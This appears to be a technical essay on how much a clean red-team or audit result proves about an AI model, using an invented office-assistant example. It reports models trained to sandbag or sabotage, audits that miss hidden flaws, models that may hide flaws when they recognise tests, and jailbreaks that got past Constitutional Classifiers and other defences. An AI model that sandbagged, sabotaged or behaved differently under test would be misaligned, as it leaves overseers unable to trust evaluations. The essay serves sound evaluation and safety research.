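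The investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was highest, at 51.3%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the simpler of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate was lowest, at 22.2%, on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. If a company assumed these rates for its own search, three independent runs that found nothing would lower the probability of the flaw from 50% to 10% in the first case and 32% in the second. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

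These averages also combine very different success rates for different behaviours. With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model. Three runs that found nothing would almost rule out a flaw like the first, but would lower the probability of a flaw like the second only from 50% to 45%. A company that planted only an easy flaw could therefore get a high success rate and still learn little about its search's ability to find the flaw that worries it.

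A new tool can help an investigator find some flaws and make it worse at finding others. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of automated test conversations, its successes at detecting models that defer to mistaken users rose from 17 to 41 in 64 runs. Its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, as it followed the leads in the summaries and explored less on its own. Testers who add a tool after running a control therefore need to run the control again.

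*AuditBench* measures only $q_1$. The investigator has to make ten guesses about every model, so it can never declare one sound. Experiments that include sound models suggest that false reports can be a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were sound, but their makers had given them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the team. After 160 person-hours, the team had flagged all three sound models and only one of the two flawed ones.

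Taylor and colleagues then gave the team another 80 hours and let it retrain the models. The team identified the flawed model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a trial game) and one team are too few to estimate detection rates. But the result shows that a careful team can do badly when sound models look suspicious.

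An automated auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had a similar weakness. It read sets of 50 answers from a model and decided whether the model had a hidden quirk. On two models with no planted quirk, it correctly reported none in only 18% and 8% of cases under one set of questions. It usually reported a hidden goal of maximising user engagement.

Such an auditor will rarely pass any model, but a pass could still be good evidence that the model is sound. If the auditor passed 8% of sound models and 1% of flawed ones, a pass would cut the odds of a flaw to an eighth of what they were before the audit. The company would need to measure both rates to know how strong the evidence is. It should also count only reports of the flaw in question, since a vague claim about user engagement isn't a false report of a payroll leak.

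The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's test of its own auditing procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and tested them alongside two models without that flaw. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to examine the results of a lighter version of the audit, including about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. He classified all five models correctly.

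With so few models, though, the intervals are wide. Finding three flaws out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%, and no false alarms on two sound models with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide their sabotage, and the researcher knew to look for it.

In the same experiment, the automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and scores. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A control should therefore include every step up to the final report. If the office assistant's experts find a leak but the person who compiles their results leaves it out, the campaign has missed the flaw.

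### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

A finding rate measured on a planted flaw is useful only if the search would do about as well on a natural one, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models, each trained on a narrow subject, with their activity before that training. Even on unrelated text, the difference revealed what the training had been about. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good as one that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

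This evidence applies most directly to audits that examine a model's internals. The experts who tested the office assistant only typed messages, so they couldn't have seen these traces. But a planted flaw can also be too easy to find through messages. If the flawed copy sends out payroll data whenever anyone mentions a contractor, an expert will find that flaw sooner than a flaw triggered only by an unusual combination of requests. The company should therefore make the planted flaw about as rare as the one it is worried about, and measure that rarity before the control begins.

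Researchers can also make the training less obvious by mixing unrelated text into the training data. This removed most of the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that the internal activity and written reasoning of a model organism, meaning a model with a planted flaw, look natural. It also cites evidence that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained such models, so passing these checks may not be enough.

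Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it and their written reasoning couldn't reveal it. A model that came to underperform on its own might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

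Testers can instead use a control with a natural flaw, such as an earlier version of the assistant that leaked data to a real customer. This avoids artificial training, but the choice is still biased towards flaws that are easy to find, since the company knows about this one only because somebody found it.

My own reading of these replies shouldn't go into a calculation, but their direction is useful. If planted flaws are usually easier to find than natural ones, the measured rate for planted flaws is an upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

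A search that finds only one planted flaw in ten has therefore done badly whichever side is right, and its clean results deserve little weight. If it finds nine in ten, it has passed a necessary test, and readers can allow for the doubt by recalculating with a lower detection rate, as in the table for the office assistant.

Software engineers have faced the same difficulty. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills proposed adding known bugs to a program, or "seeding" it, before testing. Testers might then find 30 real bugs and 12 of 20 seeded ones, or 60%. If they also found 60% of the real bugs, the program had 50, and 20 remain. This estimate is too low if real bugs are harder to find than seeded ones. When testers find no real bugs, the estimate of how many remain is zero, even if they found few of the seeded ones. The 60% is still useful then, because it implies that the testers had a 40% chance of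 missing any single real bug that was equally hard to find.

Seeding takes much less work in software. In mutation testing, a program makes many small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and engineers count how many their tests detect. They can try thousands of faults this way, while the company would have to train its assistant for each new flaw and then pay experts to look for it. An engineer can also undo a seeded bug by restoring one line, but training a model to have one flaw may change its behaviour elsewhere. In the study of narrow training, some of the models trained to give risky financial advice became more generally misaligned. An expert who notices such a side effect may then find the planted flaw, although a natural flaw might not have given that clue.

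## Reading a clean result after repairs, updates and new attacks

Many clean results come from a retest. Testers find failures, developers repair them, the testers send the same prompts again, and the company reports the clean run. The invented report doesn't state whether testers had already run its 600 prompts before a round of repairs, which affects how to interpret its zero failures.

### Rerunning the prompts that failed

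Before its partial repair, the braking controller failed to prevent a crash when the car ahead braked at 9 m/s². After the repair, the same run ends with 3.7 metres to spare, but the cars still crash at 11 m/s². Repeating the run at 9 m/s² therefore tests the repair but gives very little evidence about the rest of the controller.

Developers can repair a language model even more narrowly. Suppose 12 of the 600 prompts made the office assistant leak, and the developers added a filter that recognises those 12. A rerun of the 600 prompts will be clean however often the assistant leaks on other prompts. The 0.50% bound doesn't apply to the rerun, because the developers fitted the assistant to those prompts. The rerun is still worth doing, since it shows when a repair doesn't work or a later change has undone it.

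To learn about the assistant as a whole, testers need prompts that the developers haven't seen. They could show the developers the results from 40 of the 60 templates and hold back the other 20. They should hold back whole templates, because a repair that works on nine variants of a template will probably work on the tenth. If the 200 held-out prompts cause no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1.5% if the prompts are independent and 14% if variants of the same template always give the same result.

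Testers can also keep all of some attackers' work out of the training data and test on it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testing filters on about 7,000 exchanges from such attackers. However, they used the same test set to choose how to weight two combined filters, which makes the reported attack success rate too low. The effect was probably small, because equal weights did almost as well.

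A held-out set loses its value once developers have used its results to make repairs. Writing new prompts for every round avoids this, but each round is another chance to get a clean result by luck. If the leak rate stays at 0.5% through five useless repairs, and the testers send 600 fresh prompts after each one, the chance that at least one round is clean is about 22%. Applying the Bonferroni correction to the five planned rounds raises the upper bound on the leak rate after a clean round to 0.76%.

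### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The failures from an earlier round can help estimate how many kinds remain. Suppose the assistant leaked 12 times in 500 independent attempts, seven times through quoted email threads and once each in five other ways. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of further attempts that would show a new kind of failure is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{5}{500} = 1\%,$$

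where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of attempts.

To see why this works, set aside one attempt and ask whether it shows a kind of failure that the other 499 don't. This is true of exactly five attempts, or 1% of them, so one more attempt should show something new about as often. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the average value of the estimate is

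$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is the chance that an attempt shows a kind absent from $n-1$ others.

Repairing all six known kinds doesn't affect this 1%. Rerunning the old 500 prompts would produce no failures, but 500 new prompts would produce none only about 0.7% of the time.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for 12 hours. None of the 63.6 million inputs crashed it, but 447 paths through the code had run exactly once, so he estimated that about seven in a million further inputs would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. His method counts a first crash as a new kind of behaviour, so the estimate also gives an upper limit on the residual risk, which *Dependency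 aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug.

The company could do the same with the assistant's sequences of actions. If six sequences each occurred only once in 600 clean attempts, about 1% of further attempts should show a new sequence. For leaks alone, the exact bound of 0.50% is tighter than this Good-Turing figure. That is true whenever more than three kinds have occurred only once in independent attempts. The Good-Turing figure is more useful as a sign of how much of the assistant's behaviour the testers haven't seen.

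The estimate assumes that all attempts, including future ones, are independent draws from the same source. If ten variants of a template all trigger the same rare leak, that leak won't count as seen once, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on how people sort failures. If a reviewer files the five unusual leaks under one heading, they become one kind seen five times, and the estimate falls from 1% to zero. Even with agreed headings, chance could easily have produced two or nine kinds seen once instead of five.

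Böhme adds that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer could generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the claim to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient.

A search that learns from its results breaks the assumption of a constant source. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. An estimate based on the whole campaign includes earlier, less effective attempts, so it can understate what the next attempt will find. In Böhme's earlier experiment, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes. A related forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme found that the estimates improved as campaigns went on, and the 2021 paper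 proposes ways to correct the bias. I wouldn't rely on those corrections for a human expert, who may suddenly understand a weakness after a hundred useless messages.

The estimate is zero when testers find no failures, because no kind of failure has occurred exactly once. It is also zero when every known kind has occurred at least twice. Like 600 clean prompts, a zero estimate does not prove that the assistant is safe.

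### What happened to Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check prompts and responses for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained them on examples generated from a list of written rules, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic has published a clean result, a later successful attack and tests of several new versions.

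In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimated that 183 were active. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine contained answers to more than six.

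This was a serious test, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it wasn't practical to deploy. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of held-out automated attacks, but the human testers had never attacked that version. One of the testers' reports had appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, until the researchers traced it to a software error that released up to 128 tokens after a filter had flagged the response. They didn't count it against the classifiers. That is fair for a claim about the classifiers, but an attacker can use harmful output whichever component failed to stop it.

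In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have produced a second clean result.

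The break doesn't mean that the first result was wrong or that the system has since become weaker. If we treat each of the 183 active testers as one campaign, their failure gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that such a person finds a universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found one. At that rate, 183 people would all fail about 58% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and gave different feedback.

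Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. In normal use, the company could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filters and fix weaknesses as it found them.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

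| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Those that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The zero in the third row applies only to people in the paid bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

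The production version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but it had the fewest attempts. If universal jailbreaks were as common as in the first version, testers would still find none in 198,000 attempts about 32% of the time, assuming the discoveries are independent. The improvement may be real, since the production version also had fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but finding no universal jailbreaks adds little evidence for it.

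In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version. The next month, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues presented what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) then tested the attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The attack got past the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

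Anthropic may have changed the classifier between January and these tests, so the tests may not be a strict repeat. The January result still describes what bounty hunters achieved in 1,736 hours, but it can't support a claim about well-resourced attackers with automated tools.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

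A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one defence, MetaSecAlign, but the new attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the rate was as low as 1% with the fixed attacks and above 95% with adapted ones. The defences hadn't changed, so the original results were accurate for the attacks tested but misleading about others. The researchers checked every success by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the higher rates.

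Some defences did better. A filter called PIGuard held the attack success rate to 71%. Another defence, MELON, held it to 76% against an attack that didn't use knowledge of how MELON works, and to 95% against one that did. These are still poor results for anyone relying on the defences to stop a determined attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of its attacks had access to a filter's confidence score. It therefore shows that the defences can fail, but not what resources an outsider would need to break them. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the entrants together succeeded in every case and an automated search succeeded in 69% of them, but this comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program.

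Some clean or nearly clean results have lasted. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the study with the five-judge panel, tested older, fixed disguises for harmful requests on two 2026 models, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. Confirmed success rates were 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5. But an adaptive search still succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. A company that tests only with older attacks can therefore expect good results for a long time, even if its model remains vulnerable to adaptive ones.

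Clean results probably fail less often than published cases suggest. A broken defence makes a more interesting paper than one that survives further attacks, and researchers tend to choose targets they expect to break. We also rarely hear about clean results that nobody re-tested. Twelve broken defences out of twelve are good evidence that fixed attacks make a poor test, but we can't use them to estimate the chance that someone will overturn a particular company's result.

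### When the result expires

A clean result may not hold for a new version of a model, even when the attacks stay the same. Under a simple persuasion attack, Fable 5 produced no confirmed failures in about 300 requests involving intellectual property, which gives an upper bound of 1.0% on its failure rate. Its successor, Fable 5.1, failed on 16 of the same requests, or 5.3%. Across all subjects, the attack's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Under adaptive search, however, the failure rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

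*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. Its author stands by the direction of the change but not its exact size. Either way, the clean result for Fable 5 would have been a bad guide to Fable 5.1.

Other changes affect different parts of a claim, so they call for different tests.

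| Change | What the old result no longer covers | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | How the model responds to any prompt | The whole test, with old and fresh prompts |
| New instructions or settings | Responses that depended on the old ones | Known failures and a fresh sample |
| A new tool, data source or permission | Actions that were impossible in the test | A search aimed at the new access |
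| A filter removed, loosened or replaced | Failures that the old filter blocked | Attacks on the new set-up |
| New users | The failure rate in ordinary use | A sample of the new users' requests |
| A new attack method | Claims about what attackers can achieve | Campaigns that use the new method |

The last two can happen without any change to the assistant, so a company that watches only its own software will miss them. If it rents its model from another firm, it may miss the first as well. It should ask for a version that won't change, or regularly resend a small set of prompts to see whether the responses have changed.

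Clean results also don't simply add up across versions. Suppose the company updates the assistant every month and sends each version 600 fresh prompts. After a year without a leak, it has 7,200 clean attempts. These give an upper bound of about 0.04% on the average leak rate of the 12 versions, but the bound for the newest version alone is still 0.50%.

Besides these triggers, the company needs a deadline for the next test, because attackers may not publish a new method. It could set the deadline using a guess at how often new methods appear. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone finds an attack the old test would have missed, the chance that this has happened reaches 14% after three months and 46% after a year. A company willing to accept a 15% chance of relying on an outdated result would then test every three months. It can revise the 5% as it learns how often its repeat tests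 find something new. A confirmed leak, or a run of near misses in the assistant's logs, should prompt an earlier test.

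## Writing the finding and deciding what to do

A reader needs ten facts to use a clean result. The one-page form below lists them for the office assistant, assuming that the company has since tested its judge on 50 known leaks, released the campaign logs and run the planted-flaw control, with the results given earlier.

| Field | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | Typed requests rarely get the assistant to send private data outside the company |
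| Target | An assistant with email access; version, instructions, filters and settings not stated |
| Failure criterion | A complete item of private data reaches someone outside the company |
| Judge sensitivity | The judge flagged 40 of 50 known leaks (80%, with a lower bound of 66%) |
| Inputs | 600 single typed prompts from 60 templates, half of them about customer records; no instructions hidden in emails or files |
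| Search | A fixed set of prompts, and three experts who tried two, eight and seven approaches; six near misses in the third campaign |
| Effort | One response per prompt; campaigns of 150, 100 and 120 messages; hours, cost and skill not stated |
| Control result | Experts found the planted payroll flaw in 6 of 10 campaigns and reported it in none of 10 on a sound copy; nobody checked whether the assistant recognised tests |
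| Bound | 0.92% if all 600 results are independent; 9.0% if variants of a template always give the same result |
| Expiry | Three months after the test, or as soon as the model, instructions, tools, filters or users change |

Both bounds allow for leaks that the judge misses. The higher one treats each template as a single attempt.

The gaps in the form are useful too. The company can probably complete the target row from its own records. If it can't, nobody knows whether the testers attacked the assistant now in use, and the other nine entries are worth little.

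### Kaur's template and claims table

Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 fields, which a company would complete once for each model and category of harm. It covers the statistics in more detail than the form above, including fields for what counts as one trial, how much evidence the company required, and how much better new kinds of attack do than known ones. But it has no field for the target's version and settings, the judge's sensitivity, the effort spent or an expiry date.

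*Audit Cards* (2025) addresses two of those gaps, with fields for the time, computing power and money available to auditors and for the conditions that would make an audit obsolete. It also covers the auditors' pay and conflicts of interest, which a company should include if its own staff did the testing.

One field in Kaur's template could mislead a company that follows it literally. Her correction for related prompts needs the number of prompts in each cluster, but the template uses the same symbol, $m$, for the number of responses per prompt. The office assistant gave one response to each prompt, so $m$ would be 1 and the effective sample size would stay at 600, however similar the ten variants of a prompt template were.

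Kaur also calculates how many independent clean attempts each kind of claim needs. The columns show the failure rate that worries the company, and the acceptable rate is half that rate.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has an upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The result halves the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
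| A model with the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The claim in the first row is true but means little unless the company states the bound, because even ten clean attempts give a bound of 26%. With 600 independent prompts and a perfect judge, the company could make every claim in the 1% column except the last. If results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, it can no longer make the claim about a tenth either, because the odds fall only to about an eighth of their earlier value. In the 0.1% column, it can only state a bound.

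Published results often lack the numbers this table requires. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released with their models between 2023 and May 2025. She found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and attempts, and nothing about how strongly the outcomes were related. Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that poor reporting could reduce red teaming to an "approval-stamping process".

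A report can give exact counts and still leave the rate of harmful responses unknown. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and users receive responses one at a time, so the rate per response is the important one. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

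Kaur's review doesn't cover the system cards of 2026, some of which include more detail, but gaps remain. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns, and OpenAI's card has no equivalent figures.

### Three conclusions from one test

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that red teaming gives an indicator of how a model might fail, but that people often treat it as a guarantee. A company that made this mistake might write:

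> Extensive expert red teaming has confirmed that our assistant does not leak private data.

This turns three campaigns and 600 prompts into a claim about every possible request. A cautious lawyer might replace it with:

> Our red team found no leaks. However, no test can cover every situation, and results may vary in use.

Every word of that is true, but it would be equally true after six prompts or six million, so it gives a customer no help in deciding whether to connect the assistant to payroll. Suppose the company's records show that the testers used the current release with its filters on. The evidence then supports this version:

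> We tested whether typed requests could get the current release of our assistant to send private data outside the company. None of 600 prompts did. The upper bound on the leak rate for prompts like these is between 0.92% and 9.0%, depending on how closely related the prompts are. Three experts also failed to cause a leak, although one got the assistant to draft six emails that would have leaked data if sent. In a control, experts found a planted payroll leak in six of ten campaigns. We did not test instructions hidden in emails or files, and we do not know whether the assistant recognised the tests. This finding is valid for three months, or for less time if we change the assistant or who uses it.

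It is longer, but a customer can act on it. For instance, a firm that receives a lot of email from strangers can see that the test did not cover the firm's main risk.

### Reading a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a clean result in its summary of cybersecurity tests: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published three weeks earlier, has almost the same sentence.

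Just before that sentence, Anthropic explains that it has temporarily kept a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms, so it evidently doesn't treat the clean result as proof that the filters are secure. The summary also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The clean result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about the model without its filters.

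"Opus 5.5 is secure against jailbreaks" would therefore overclaim, and "Anthropic found no critical jailbreak, but no safeguard is perfect" would add only a platitude. A fair summary would be:

> Anthropic found no jailbreak of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards that it rates as critical. This result does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and it does not apply to the model without those safeguards. Anthropic has kept the filters stricter than it eventually intends them to be.

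To judge how strong this evidence is, a reader also needs Anthropic's definition of "critical", the hours of testing and the testers' level of access.

News coverage can also overstate a result. Anthropic reported that no prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). These results are very good compared with those of other models, but persistent attackers still sometimes succeed, so the problem is smaller but not solved.

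### How much evidence is enough

Whether the company should deploy the assistant depends on the costs of being wrong as well as on the evidence. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the expected cost of deploying a flawed system is no higher than the expected cost of a needless delay. Let $L$ be the loss ratio, the first cost divided by the second, and let $O_0$ be the odds of the flaw before the test. The odds after the test must then be at most $1/L$. Since a clean result multiplies the odds by $\Lambda_0$, the rule becomes

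$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Suppose a payroll leak would cost the company 100 times as much as a needless delay, and the flaw is as likely to be present as absent before the test. Then $\tau$ is 0.01. If each campaign has an independent 60% chance of finding the flaw when it is present, the three clean campaigns give a factor of 0.064, so the expected cost of deploying is still 6.4 times that of waiting. Five clean campaigns would give a factor of 0.0102, just above $\tau$, and six would give 0.0041, which is below it.

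People will disagree about both the chance of a flaw and the costs. The company may point to its careful design and give the flaw a 10% chance, while a critic who remembers leaks from similar products gives it 90%. The costs are harder to agree on, because the company pays for a delay but its employees bear much of the harm if their salaries leak, so a company that counts only its own losses will set $L$ too low.

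The table shows how many clean campaigns each combination requires.

| Loss ratio | Flaw 10% likely at first | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

At a loss ratio of 100, the optimist can deploy now, while the critic wants five more campaigns. The company could settle the dispute with fairly little effort by running the five. It could also base the starting probability on its own history. If two of its last eight releases had a comparable leak, that probability is 25% and four clean campaigns are enough.

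Disputes about the searches can matter much more than disputes about the prior. If the assistant recognises tests and this halves the finding rate to 30%, the company needs 13 campaigns instead of six. If the finding rate stays at 60% but the campaigns' results have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 570 under the beta-binomial model. Whether the experts are really independent therefore deserves more discussion than the prior.

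The company should write down the loss ratio, the starting odds and the resulting threshold before the test, so that it can't choose them to fit the result. thezvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model doesn't reach Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have counted as reaching it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

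The rule also covers only two options, deploying and waiting. A pilot that gives the assistant no payroll access might reduce the loss ratio to 10. At even odds, the three clean campaigns would then be enough to justify the pilot but not full release. The six near misses are still a reason to finish the third campaign first.

### When tests can't support the claim

The last field in Kaur's template is for failures too rare for any affordable test to rule out, and the company uses it to state what it relies on instead of testing. Four alternatives are practical for the office assistant.

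The company can limit the assistant's permissions, for example by removing its access to the payroll file or requiring a person to approve each email to an outsider. These limits work even against attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the assistant has no other way to reach the data and the person reads each email before approving it.

It can also prove something about a small component. Suppose a short program sits between the assistant and the mail server and blocks any message $m$ whose recipient $r$ isn't on an approved list $W$. The requirement is

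$$\Box\left[\text{sends}(m,r) \rightarrow r \in W\right].$$

This requirement contains no vague word like "reveals", so engineers can prove that the program meets it for every input, including emails with hidden instructions. The proof doesn't cover leaks to people on the list or through a shared link or calendar invitation. The restriction also makes the assistant less convenient, since it can no longer write to a new customer without help.

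Monitoring catches some failures after deployment. If the company holds outgoing messages for ten minutes while a monitoring program checks them, it can stop a leak that the program detects. Otherwise it may learn about the leak only after the outsider has read the file.

In a staged release, a small group uses the assistant first. Their requests are a sample of real use, unlike the 60 templates. If reviewers check 2,995 independent requests and find no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate for that group's use is 0.1%. That bound won't apply to later users who ask for different things.

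The large developers combine such measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes confining models to sandboxes during research, monitoring them closely in internal use, and adding safeguards against misuse before outside release. Anthropic limits the more permissive Mythos models to vetted users. It admits that its newest models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to Help Net Security, it also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the models' internals.

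### Tests that share a blind spot

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Multiplying the factors from all the tests in it is wrong if the same problem could have made every test miss the flaw.

Suppose the assistant has the flaw, and there is a probability $b$ that no test of this kind could reveal it, perhaps because the assistant recognises them all. Otherwise, each of $n$ tests independently finds it with probability $q$. If a sound assistant always passes, $n$ clean tests multiply the odds by

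$$b + (1-b)(1-q)^n.$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$, six clean campaigns give a factor of 0.104 instead of 0.0041. More campaigns can't bring it below 0.1, so the company can't reach its target of 0.01 this way. Kaur reaches the same conclusion from information theory. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the total evidence from all the tests can't exceed the amount that strategy allows.

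Outside testing doesn't necessarily solve this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, in which attackers compromise the best model 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Anthropic's models are close behind. This is consistent with the 2.0% in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. But both figures come from Gray Swan's tests, so both could miss an attack that its staff don't know about, even though Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

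A safety case should therefore list each shared assumption once and show which evidence depends on it. If the monitor uses the same judge as the original test, the list for the office assistant might look like this.

| Evidence | Needs the judge to catch leaks in attachments | Needs the assistant to behave normally when it recognises a test | Covers instructions hidden in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
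| 600 prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three campaigns, checked against the mail log | No | Yes | No |
| Monitor on outgoing email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approved-recipient program | No | No | Yes |

The results of the prompts and campaigns both depend on how the assistant behaves when it recognises a test, so even together they can't rule out a flaw it hides during tests. The approved-recipient program adds more than a seventh campaign would, because it doesn't depend on that behaviour.

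Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument in this form. Its section on misaligned models makes eight main claims and states a degree of confidence in most of them, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Such a limitation is most useful when the report names every claim it would weaken, since readers might otherwise discount only one of them.

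Nobody has a reliable formula for combining all these kinds of evidence. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its evidence could jointly supply, but she isn't sure that this idea will work for arguments that mix numbers with expert judgement. The company can still record the problem in plain words:

> The 600 prompts and the three campaigns depend on the assistant behaving normally when it recognises a test. If the payroll flaw exists, we think there is a 10% chance the assistant would hide it from every test of this kind. So however many of these tests find nothing, they cannot reduce the odds of the flaw to less than a tenth of what they were before testing. For emails to outsiders, we rely on the approved-recipient program instead.
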